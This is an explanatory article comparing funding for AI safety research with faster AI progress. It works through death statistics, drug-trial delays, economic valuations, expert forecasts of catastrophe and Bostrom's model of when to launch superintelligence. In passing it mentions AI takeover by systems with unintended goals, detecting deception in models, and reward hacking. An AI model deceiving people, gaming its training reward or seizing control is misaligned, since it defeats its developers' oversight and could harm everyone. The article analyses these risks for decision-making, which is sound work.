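# Weighing AI safety research against faster AI progress: near-term benefits and long-run effects

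## Stating the choice so that the two sides can be compared

AI safety research is work meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems less likely to cause serious harm, especially harm from pursuing goals their developers did not intend. AI acceleration means making advanced AI arrive sooner. Money, researchers and political effort can go to either. Supporters of safety research worry that advanced AI could kill people or take power from them, perhaps permanently. Supporters of acceleration expect advanced AI to cure diseases and raise living standards, and point out that people die while waiting for these benefits. Philosophers have argued over versions of this choice since at least 2003, when Nick Bostrom claimed in the essay *Astronomical Waste* that lowering the chance of extinction matters far more than hastening technology.

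Some funders support both AI safety research and faster AI progress. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of grantmakers, lists Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Its AI portfolio leans toward broadly beneficial AI and faster AI capabilities, but it also made 27 safety grants in 2025, worth about $10 million. A program officer there with $1 million left to give could fund either a team that looks for ways to detect deception in AI models or a team that gets models to learn faster from less data. A researcher with a job offer from each team faces the same choice about the next few years of work.

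AI safety research receives far less money than AI development. Coefficient Giving, the largest safety funder, committed $168 million to the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025. An extra $1 billion would be about 0.35 percent of that investment, but nearly three times what Coefficient Giving committed to safety that year. This does not show that a dollar does more good in safety research, because a small field can run short of people who know how to use the money. Coefficient Giving names its own staff time as the main limit on its growth.

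### What the terms mean

Near-term effects are effects on people alive now or born in the next few decades. For example, acceleration might bring a cure for Alzheimer's disease in 2035 instead of 2040. Long-run effects still matter thousands to billions of years from now. Safety research would have a long-run effect if it changed what the dominant civilization values a million years from now.

The direct effect of acceleration is to bring about the same future earlier. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this an "advancement". His *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* represents humanity's value at each moment as a curve, so the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. An advancement shifts the curve to the left, and a delay shifts it to the right. Any other consequence of an action, such as a change in the chance of catastrophe or in who holds power, is an indirect effect. Ord's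 *On the Value of Advancing Progress* describes the contrast more plainly as one between where humanity is going and how soon it gets there.

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys most of the value the future could have had, by extinction or otherwise. AI takeover means that AI systems with unintended goals take lasting control from humans. Whether a takeover would be an existential catastrophe depends on what the AI systems did with the future, and even people who agree on nearly everything else have different views on that.

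Some of the disagreement is moral. The philosopher William MacAskill defines longtermism as the idea that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. In its strong form, it is the idea that this is the main priority. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, whoever has it. It therefore counts people who do not exist yet, and also AI systems if they can have wellbeing. A person-affecting view, as used here, counts only the interests of people who already exist.

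Even a single author can reach different answers depending on which of these views he adopts. In 2003 Bostrom counted all possible future generations and found that even a very long delay in technology could be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts only existing people and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. The two results are compatible because they answer different moral questions.

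### Funding safety and delaying AI

People often confuse two decisions in this debate. One is how to use a given person's time or a given sum of money, and the other is whether to delay AI so that safety work can catch up.

A safety grant need not delay AI progress, because the companies that build AI carry on as before while somebody else studies how to make their systems safer. A researcher who leaves a capabilities team for a safety team does slow the old team a little, but the main cost of the grant is whatever else the money could have bought.

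Delay does a different kind of harm, because everyone has to wait for the benefits. Bostrom compares this to a heart patient who could put off a risky operation until a better surgeon is available, but who might die of the disease in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might have saved some of them, though nobody knows how many.

Delay can still appeal to a safety researcher because it gives everyone in the field more time. Suppose that 600 people do technical safety research and that advanced AI is 60 months away. One researcher who works the whole time contributes 60 person-months. A delay of a tenth of a month, or about three days, also adds 60 person-months across the 600 researchers. If one person could bring about a three-day delay, it would add as much research as five years of that person's own work. But roughly half a million people die in three days,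 and any of those deaths that earlier AI would have prevented count against the delay, but not against the five years of research.

The decisions also differ in who can make them. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. A general slowdown would need rival companies, and probably rival governments, to act together. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier" (reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). Fortune (2026) reported that they want the US government to back an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown now. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows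 for safety slowdown* (2026), they also acknowledged that no single company is in a position to slow down alone.

An argument about one decision may therefore have little bearing on the other. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has co-founded an AI startup, is among the more careful defenders of acceleration. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he says he would accept a one-year delay that cut the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Both judgments are about delay, so a reader who agrees with them can still fund safety research that doesn't slow AI development.

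AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists reasons why a supporter of safety research might not want to slow AI. For example, safety work may be most useful just before dangerous systems exist, in which case extra years at an earlier stage would help little.

Someone who wants more safety research can compare funding and regulation as ways to get it. *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* uses a rough model in which alignment progress depends on the time available and the number of trained experts. Doubling the time until superintelligence might double both, because newcomers would have time to train, while doubling the funding might double only the number of experts. That seems to favor regulation, but the post does not draw that conclusion and instead considers current safety spending, since a small budget is far easier to double than the time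 remaining. The model also leaves out what everyone else would lose by waiting, so it cannot settle whether a delay is worthwhile.

### Barnett's four effects and the same-period rule

The clearest layout of the comparison comes from a forum argument. *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* is a thread that Barnett opened in 2020 on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. The relevant exchange took place on February 3–5, 2024. Barnett asked why so few effective altruists had explored the case for acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that on a purely longtermist view the direct effect of acceleration is tiny, so that indirect effects decide the matter. Barnett wanted to know what it was tiny compared to. By the third day he had set out four effects, two for each action:

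| | Near-term effect | Possible long-run effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety research | AIs are more likely to be kind to people alive now or soon | AIs in the very distant future are more likely to share human values |
| AI acceleration | People alive now get advanced technology sooner | A large population with low income per head becomes more likely than a small, richer one |

In the last entry, Barnett counts AIs as part of the population, so faster AI development is a kind of population growth. Under total utilitarianism, a very large population is generally better than a small one, even if each member has less. If support for growth today makes growth more likely later, acceleration now could leave a larger population in the far future. Barnett considers this speculative, along with the idea that safety research will shape values in the far future.

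Barnett offered the four effects in reply to an argument he thought he saw in the thread, that safety research is better because it has a large long-run benefit while acceleration has a small near-term one. The flaw is that both actions could have effects in both periods. "You need to compare both effects, on both time horizons," he wrote. Greenblatt replied that this was not his argument, but agreed that nobody in the thread had compared the long-run effects in any detail.

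The two actions should be compared over the same period, and the near-term effect of one should never be set against the long-run effect of the other. An example with invented figures shows how much this can matter. Suppose a safety grant lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people alive by one in a million. That saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Suppose an acceleration grant of the same size brings life-saving technology forward by one hour. About 7,000 people die in an hour, so if the technology would have saved half of them, the grant saves 3,500. Over the near term, the safety grant saves a little more than twice as many lives, but slightly different guesses would put acceleration ahead.

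Now suppose the catastrophe would also prevent 10²³ future lives, a number that Barnett takes from Bostrom's 2003 essay. The safety grant is then worth 10¹⁷ lives. Comparing that figure with the 3,500 patients heavily favors safety, but it omits the acceleration grant's effect on the far future. If speeding up AI raises the chance of the same catastrophe by even one in ten million, the acceleration grant loses 10¹⁶ future lives. If it lowers the chance by that much, the grant gains as many. Either figure is far larger than 3,500, so a fair long-run comparison has to include it.

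Advocates of acceleration also break the rule if they compare cures for living patients with the doubtful influence of safety research on values a million years from now, and ignore the living people an AI catastrophe would kill.

A comparison can follow the rule and still rest on a weak assumption. In the same thread, a commenter named emre kaplan judged a 2 percent better chance of reaching "utopia" instead of "mediocrity" far more important than reaching utopia ten years sooner. Both options cover the whole future, so the periods match. But the comparison assumes that an action today can change the odds by 2 percent and that the improvement would last.

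Barnett's table is itself incomplete because it lists only benefits. Another commenter, Will Aldred, asked whether acceleration could have permanent effects by making AI takeover more likely. If it could, that harm belongs in both columns of the acceleration row, because a takeover might both kill people alive now and determine who controls the future.

Barnett also concluded from the table that, because both long-run effects are so speculative, it is generally better to do what helps most in the near term while keeping the long run in mind. On that basis, he saw no strong case that safety research is better than acceleration. The same-period rule alone does not support this conclusion. Dropping the long-run column is fair only if no one can predict the long-run effects of either action, and that needs its own argument.

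### What a reader has to estimate

The table needs six estimates. The first three are enough to compare the two actions over the next few decades, provided that neither has large side effects.

1. People helped: how many people alive now each action would save or make better off, and by how much. For acceleration this depends on how much illness advanced AI would prevent and how quickly treatments would reach patients.

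2. Risk reduced: how far each action lowers the chance of catastrophe. A worldwide delay might plausibly change it by whole percentage points, but a single grant would change it by a minute fraction of one.

3. Time gained: how much sooner advanced AI would arrive. Ord guesses that advancing all human progress by one year might take an effort comparable to that of everyone alive working for a year, and so expects realistic advancements to be closer to days. AI alone may be easier to hurry.

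4. Persistence: the chance that an effect survives into the far future. The alternative is washing out, in which the effect fades until the far future is the same, in expectation, as it would have been without the action.

5. Value of the alternative future: how good the future would be if AIs with unintended goals ran it instead of humans. The smaller the difference, the less there is to gain in the long run from preventing a takeover.

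6. Side effects: what each action does besides its main purpose. Safety research might make AI more useful and so speed it up, while acceleration might change which company or country reaches advanced AI first.

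## Estimating what each does for people alive now

Acceleration could help people alive now by curing their illnesses and raising their incomes. Safety research could help them by making AI systems more reliable and by lowering the chance that an AI catastrophe kills them. The benefits of acceleration are easier to estimate, because statisticians record deaths and incomes every year and nobody has observed an AI catastrophe.

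### How many deaths earlier AI could prevent

Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, which Our World in Data keeps up to date, report that 63 million people died in 2025, out of a population of 8.2 billion. That is about 173,000 people a day, or 62 million a year if the daily figure is rounded to 170,000. If advanced AI prevented every death from the day it arrived, bringing it forward by a year would save about 62 million lives, which is roughly the most it could save.

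Barnett's estimate is well above this limit. He says a ten-year delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths that faster medical progress might have prevented. At 62 million deaths a year, 620 million people die in ten years from all causes, including car crashes, murders and wars. The annual number is rising as the world's population ages, but it would have to average close to 100 million for Barnett's figure to be right. That might happen in a delay that began several decades from now, but for a delay that began today, his figure is about one and a half times the expected number of deaths from all causes.

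A realistic estimate has to shrink the 62 million twice. AI could prevent only some deaths, and a year's head start for AI may bring treatments forward by less than a year if something else is holding them up. Call the fraction of the head start that reaches patients the pass-through. Then:

lives saved = 62 million × share of deaths AI could prevent × pass-through × years gained

If AI could prevent half of all deaths, and each year of acceleration brought treatments to patients half a year sooner, a year of acceleration would save 15.5 million lives, or about 42,000 per day. If AI could prevent a tenth of deaths and treatments arrived a fifth of a year sooner, the figures would be 1.2 million and about 3,400. Preventing a death here means postponing it, and the time gained varies widely. A child who survives malaria may live another 70 years, while curing one disease in a 90-year-old may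 add only two.

The best recent evidence on the share of deaths comes from forecasts. In June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, about two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. According to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects US life expectancy, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 if progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid.

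The forecasters did not say what share of deaths this would prevent, but it can be estimated roughly from the fact that an adult's risk of dying about doubles with every eight years of age. A ten-year gap in life expectancy therefore means that, at any given age, people in the rapid scenario die at a little under half the rate of people in the slow one. One-half is thus a reasonable guess for the share of deaths prevented in a rich country late in this century. It would be too high for the first years after advanced AI arrives, and it is far from a cure for aging.

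The panel also forecast deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which together killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects 1.65 million deaths in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Many forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would account for much of this gap in the near term, and blamed the deaths on poverty and weak health systems. Effective drugs for all three diseases already exist, and a better drug does little for a patient who cannot reach a clinic. Several forecasters thought AI might still help by reducing poverty.

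### Why treatments arrive slowly

A new drug can take up to 15 years to develop and cost $2.6 billion (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Researchers first find a promising molecule, then test it in people. Phase 1 trials look for a safe dose in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 checks whether the drug seems to work in up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 compares it with the alternative in as many as 3,000. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives success rates from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA): about 70 percent of drugs pass Phase 1, 33 percent of those pass Phase 2, and 25 to 30 percent of those pass Phase 3. At these rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter trials pass all three phases.

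So far, AI has helped most with finding drug molecules. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law center at Harvard, argues that AI does little to shorten the next task, proving that a medicine works in patients. A peer-reviewed paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, but very few of the resulting medicines have got past Phase 2. Bilodeau notes that AI-developed drugs have done better than others in Phase 1, though the advantage may not last into later trials.

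As of November 18, 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the FDA should decide on in early 2027. It is a doubtful example, because the company that found it used physics simulations as well as machine learning, and its research president avoids calling it the first AI drug.

Rentosertib, a pill for a disease that scars the lungs, is a clearer case. AI proposed both the target protein and the drug molecule. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 milliliters on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 milliliters on a placebo. A Phase 3 trial with about 320 patients began in September 2026. Treatment lasts a year for each patient, and the trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results.

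David Shaywitz, who co-wrote the *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* paper, explains in *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) why faster molecule design has not made drug development as a whole much faster. His group modeled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rates at different stages of development, and found that raising the success rate in patients, especially around Phase 2, would help most. But most AI work goes into earlier stages, where data are plentiful. Scientists already know of more than a million molecules that act on biological targets, while only a few thousand drugs are on the market. Shaywitz also cites Daphne Koller, who runs an AI drug company. She argues that drug developers often aim at the wrong biological mechanism because nobody has measured human disease well enough, and that more reasoning cannot replace the missing measurements.

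All of this evidence concerns older AI. Zasocitinib's discoverers identified the compound in 2020, so its approval or rejection will be weak evidence about what models built in 2026 can do. A much better model might choose better targets, so that fewer drugs fail in Phase 2. AI can also speed up the trials themselves. Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026) reports an analysis by a Tufts University drug-development center, which suggests that AI tools could take months off the work of recruiting patients, monitoring them and interpreting the data.

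Larger savings would need an early sign, such as a blood test result, that reliably predicts whether a patient will benefit years later. Shaywitz, who once worked on such tests at Merck, warns that regulators accept them only after long experience with both the early sign and the later result. Aging is the hardest case. According to Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, showing that a treatment extends healthy life would mean following large numbers of patients for decades.

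Slow trials do not necessarily reduce the number of lives that acceleration saves. Suppose every cure reaches patients ten years after advanced AI arrives. If AI arrives in 2035, the cures come in 2045, and if it arrives in 2036, they come in 2046. The one-year delay still leads to a year's worth of preventable deaths, a decade later. Acceleration saves fewer lives if AI produces more promising drugs than hospitals can test or the FDA can review, because getting the drugs a year earlier then mostly makes the queue longer. The Petrie-Flom Center already worries about a wave of candidates reaching the FDA.

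Barnett accepts that infrastructure matters. He points out that more medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because they also needed industries that did not exist yet, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. But he argues that this favors acceleration, because general-purpose AI that can do most human jobs could build the missing industries, while a specialized medical AI could not. If he is right, the pass-through is much higher for general AI than the record of drug-discovery software would indicate. He acknowledges that general AI is also the kind that worries safety researchers most.

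Many people alive now will miss the benefits of advanced AI if it is a long way off. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panelists estimated when AI would outperform nearly all human professionals at mainly non-physical work. The median expert estimate was 2050, assuming it happens this century. At the current death rate, about 1.5 billion people will die before then, and moving the date to 2049 would save few of them.

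### Higher incomes

Advanced economies have grown by about 2 percent a year for two decades. If AI progress is rapid, the expert panel's median forecast is that they will grow by 5 percent in 2050. Emerging and developing economies grew by 4.4 percent in 2025, and the median forecast for them in the same scenario is close to 6 percent. Some panelists feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual route out of poverty, in which case the largest gains would go to the people who need them least.

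Economists disagree about how much growth to expect, mostly because they make different assumptions. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) reviews their models. Daron Acemoglu estimates AI's effect task by task and expects modest productivity gains in the near term. In other models, AI automates research, which can produce explosive growth, but only under demanding conditions. In a study of workers that Ruan cites, Humlum and Vestergaard found that people adopted chatbots quickly, with small effects on their earnings and recorded hours in the first years.

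More money may not make people rate their lives much higher. In a worldwide Gallup poll in 2025, the average rating was 5.44 out of 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's panelists mostly expected it to be 5.5 to 5.6 by 2040, whether AI progress was slow or rapid. Some pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had hardly changed it. If these ratings are the right measure of well-being, the case for acceleration depends mostly on health.

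### Clancy's trillion-dollar estimate

Even a small increase in growth can be worth a great deal. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* (April 2026), Matt Clancy, an economist at Coefficient Giving's Abundance and Growth Fund, asked what it would be worth if US income per person grew by 2.1 percent instead of 2 percent for one year, after which growth returned to 2 percent.

US output is about $90,000 per person a year, so the extra 0.1 percent is $90. Later growth builds on that higher output, so Americans stay 0.1 percent richer in later years. The average American is about 40 and might work for another 25 years. Ninety dollars a year for 25 years, for 340 million people, comes to $765 billion.

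Clancy then adds health. US life expectancy has tended to rise by about 0.1 years annually. If progress is 5 percent faster for one year, life expectancy rises by an extra 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. Clancy values a year of life at $282,000, the low end of a US government range, so the extra days are worth $1,410 per person, or $479 billion in all. Including health, the total benefit is about $1.2 trillion.

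The calculation leaves out people not yet born and does not discount later benefits. Clancy also built a fuller model that accounts for both, and its default settings also give $1.2 trillion. Clancy's *What is progress worth?* explains that the model estimates how large a fund would be needed to compensate people now and in the future for the progress they had lost.

Clancy wrote about progress in general, but others soon applied the figure to AI. In June 2026 the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted Séb Krier, who writes on AI policy. When people talk about pausing AI, Krier thinks of the enormous value that would be lost over time, the poverty that would last longer, and the "needless deaths from delayed medical advances". He says some version of a pause might be worth considering in some circumstances, but he wants strong evidence first.

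Estimating the cost of a pause from Clancy's figure requires an estimate of how much growth the pause would prevent. A pause on training the largest models would leave existing ones in use, and most economic growth still has other sources. The loss would also be smaller if AI caught up afterwards, because Clancy assumes that the extra income lasts. But advanced AI might add far more than a tenth of a point to growth. If it raised US growth from 2 to 5 percent, one more year of that growth would be worth 30 times Clancy's income figure, or about $23 trillion. The calculation covers only the United States, so it does not include the poverty elsewhere that Krier mentions.

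The figure also leaves out any benefit from a pause, which might lower the chance of a catastrophe.

Clancy's inputs can be used to put a dollar value on the deaths of all 340 million Americans, although neither he nor Krier did so. If the average American has about 40 years left to live and each year is worth $282,000, those deaths would cost about $3.8 quadrillion. A pause that gave up $1.2 trillion of progress would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of that outcome by more than about one in 3,000. Nobody knows whether a pause would lower it that much. But Krier's demand for strong evidence applies to both sides, so a person who opposes a pause also needs some reason to think it would lower the risk by less.

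### Everyday benefits of safety research

Some safety research already helps people who use AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. Companies use versions of this technique to make chatbots follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, credits Christiano with inventing it while leading alignment work at OpenAI. Barnett agrees that models have become better at doing what users want and following safety guidelines, but he gives most of the credit to experience with widely used products. The technique also made AI more useful, so it may have sped up AI progress.

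The total benefit to users could be large. The median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was that US chatbot users would need to be paid an average of about $450 a month, or $5,400 a year, to give up AI in 2026. If safety research made AI systems 1 percent more valuable, 100 million such users would gain $5.4 billion a year. But companies want reliable products anyway, so a donor can take credit only for improvements that companies would otherwise have made later or not at all.

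Safety research might also prevent accidents and attacks well short of a global catastrophe. In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among members of the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). Panelists most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. They also expected Americans to report $70 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if AI progress was rapid, compared with $46 billion if it was slow. Better safeguards on models might prevent part of that $24 billion difference, but ordinary computer security might too, so the reduction can't all be credited to safety research.

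### The chance of dying in an AI catastrophe

Safety research could do the most good for people alive now by lowering the chance of a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people, lowering its chance by 0.1 percentage points would save about 8 million lives in expectation, which is about how many people die of all causes in seven weeks. The 8 million is an average over many cases in which the research saves nobody and a few in which it saves everyone. If the catastrophe would kill only a tenth of humanity, the same reduction would save 820,000 lives in expectation.

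Estimates of the risk vary a great deal, partly because people have different events in mind. The most systematic recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's May and June survey. Panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive died within five years. The median expert answered as follows:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
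|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even the 5 percent risk in the middle of the table implies 41 million expected deaths if a tenth of humanity would die, and 410 million if everyone would. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought rapid progress was more dangerous because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt people to act before a tenth of humanity died.

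A median can hide wide disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an older project that brought together 22 people with opposing views on the danger. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The skeptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent, more than 150 times lower.

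Some surveys give high numbers because they count much smaller harms. *Prioritizing risks from AI* reports the views of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged 18 of these risks more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic results by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. But "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or only $100 billion in losses, so the result is weak evidence about the chance that most people die. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that the experts answered anonymously over three rounds in late 2025 and could revise their answers after seeing their colleagues' reasons, which helps correct mistakes but doesn't make up for missing data.

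Some of the highest recent estimates come from safety researchers. In November 2026, Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He put the chance over three years near 50 percent, but only if AI companies fail to take proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). These estimates reflect an expectation of very fast progress. In Patel's interview, he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

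A takeover might not kill everyone. In a Toronto lecture quoted in *Driverless* (Wells 2026), Christiano compared resisting such AI systems to an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. He thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the transition or soon after. Expected deaths would be his 10 percent multiplied by the share of people who would die, or about 200 million if that share were a quarter.

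The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. He was also speaking for himself. He considers current models low-risk, so he is worried about their successors. Barnett thinks the chance that AI directly causes human extinction is very low.

It is hard to say which group to trust. Safety researchers know the systems well, but people who already feared AI were more likely to enter the field. Superforecasters have good records on questions that resolve within a year or two, but that skill may not help much in predicting an event that has never happened. A reader who gives some weight to both groups will arrive at an estimate well above 0.12 percent, since even a one-in-ten chance that the concerned group is right adds 2 percentage points.

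### What a dollar of safety research achieves

There is little good evidence on the size of the risk, and even less on how much research reduces it. No experiment can compare a world with a given grant to one without it. Researchers can measure whether a technique makes a model less deceptive in a test, but not how much that lowers the chance of catastrophe. Any estimate of risk reduced per dollar therefore depends heavily on a guess about that effect.

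Some invented figures show how much depends on that guess. Suppose that the $351 million Coefficient Giving committed in 2025 removes some fraction of the total risk, and that a catastrophe would kill everyone. The table gives the cost per expected life saved at the two risk estimates from the adversarial collaboration and at 5 percent, which falls between them.

| Chance of catastrophe | Money removes a tenth of the risk | Money removes a thousandth of the risk |
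|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | $360 | $36,000 |
| 5% | $9 | $860 |
| 20% | $2 | $210 |

The highest cost, $36,000 for a whole life, is more than 16,000 times the lowest, but still much less than the $282,000 that Clancy uses for one year of life. The table leaves out the possibility that the money achieves nothing. Without that possibility, safety research looks like a bargain on almost any assumptions. But research can fail, or solve a problem that companies would have solved anyway. It can even raise the risk if it helps companies build dangerous systems sooner.

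According to Patel, Christiano expects current safety research, which includes work on preventing "reward hacking", to help with the next few generations of models. In reward hacking, a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and he hopes that AI systems will find a solution themselves. If they do, much of today's research may matter only because it makes those systems trustworthy enough to find one.

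Estimates for a single researcher depend on the same guess about how much risk the research removes. A group of 600 technical researchers working for five years would put in 3,000 researcher-years. If they removed a hundredth of a 5 percent risk of extinction, they would save 4.1 million lives in expectation, or nearly 1,400 per researcher-year. If they removed a ten-thousandth, they would save about 14 per researcher-year. Both numbers are averages, but someone deciding whether to join the field needs to know how much one more person would add. That could be far less than the average if the best projects already have enough people, or more if an important problem has nobody working on it.

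## Trading delay against risk for people alive now

Someone who cares only about people alive now still has to decide how long to wait for advanced AI. A delay gives safety researchers more time to lower the chance of catastrophe, but people keep dying of other causes in the meantime. Bostrom's 2026 paper tries to work out in detail how long the best wait would be. He deliberately leaves out future generations, and has said he would not endorse this person-affecting view as a complete guide to what to do. His results are about what would give existing people the longest and best lives, which is a narrower question than whether the world should build superintelligence soon.

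### The 97 percent threshold

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, he estimates that the average person would live another 40 years, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median person is a little over 30. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, so people would live another 1,400 years on average.

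If a launch has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true if x is below about 97 percent. The threshold is this high because the prize is 35 times as long as the life people would be risking. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people lived another 60, the threshold would be 33 percent.

The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the treatments. If only a tenth of people did, average remaining life after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the threshold would still be 77 percent. But the other nine-tenths would gain nothing, so any risk would be a loss for them. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but does not examine such questions in the paper.

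He also lets x stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A misaligned superintelligence might leave many people alive, so he thinks the tolerable chance of building one could be even higher than 97 percent. The model then treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certainty that 97 people in every 100 die. Many people would find the second plan monstrous, even though it at least leaves some survivors to carry on.

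Even if launching now is better than never launching, it may be better still to wait.

### When waiting pays

Bostrom's next model lets safety work lower the risk over time. It has four inputs:

- p is the chance that a launch now would kill everyone.
- k is the proportional rate at which safety work lowers p each year.
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch.

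After a successful launch, people live for 1/m₁ years on average, so launching now gives each person (1 − p)/m₁ expected years. Waiting slightly longer changes this in three ways. For each year of waiting, a person gains about one year of ordinary life. The risk falls by kp, which adds kp/m₁ expected years. But the person has a chance m₀ of dying before the launch, which costs m₀(1 − p)/m₁. Waiting pays if the two gains are larger than the loss:

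1 + kp/m₁ > m₀(1 − p)/m₁

Multiplying by m₁ and collecting the terms in p gives the waiting rule:

p > (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

People should wait while the risk is above this threshold and launch when it falls to that level. If the risk starts at p₀ and the threshold is p*, the best wait is ln(p₀/p*)/k years. Bostrom gets the same answer with calculus in his first appendix.

If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a fifth of its value each year, the continuous rate of decline, k, is about 0.22. With m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, the threshold is 9.8 percent and the best wait is 3.2 years.

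A higher starting risk means a longer wait. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, Bostrom finds that the best wait is 8 months from a starting risk of 20 percent and 9.4 years from 50 percent. If there is no safety progress, he finds that people should launch immediately even at a 95 percent risk, because waiting would gain them nothing. The best wait is also short when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done. It is longest when the risk is very high and progress is slow but not zero. If the risk starts at 99 percent and falls by 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is 58 years.

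In this model, better safety research shortens the best wait before launch and lowers the risk at launch. If the risk started at 20 percent and fell by 50 percent a year instead of 20 percent, the best wait would drop from 3.2 years to 2.6, and the risk at launch would drop from 9.8 percent to 3.4 percent. People who want the benefits of AI soon therefore have a reason to fund safety research.

Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Damon Binder that applies similar reasoning to humanity as a whole. Binder weighs state risk against transition risk. State risk builds up the longer humanity stays at one level of technology, as with the yearly chance of nuclear war. Transition risk comes from the step to a new level, such as launching superintelligence. In this model, the drawback of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first.

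The waiting rule covers this case if m₀ is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes and m₁ is zero. If that chance is 0.1 percent and the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, humanity should wait until the launch risk is about 0.9 percent. With the same safety progress and Bostrom's death rate, the threshold for existing people is a launch risk of 18.6 percent. The thresholds differ so much because a person is much more likely to die in a given year than humanity is. A government that thought it had a 1 percent chance of being destroyed each year would fall in between, launching at a risk of about 9 percent.

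### Today's death rate

The best length of delay depends heavily on the death rate, and Bostrom's figure of 2.5 percent a year is more than three times the actual rate. About 62 million of 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.76 percent. His figure gives the right average for remaining life, but it assumes that everyone has the same chance of dying every year. Most people alive are decades from old age, so relatively few will die in the next few years and many more will die later. Estimates for a short delay should therefore use the death rate over those few years.

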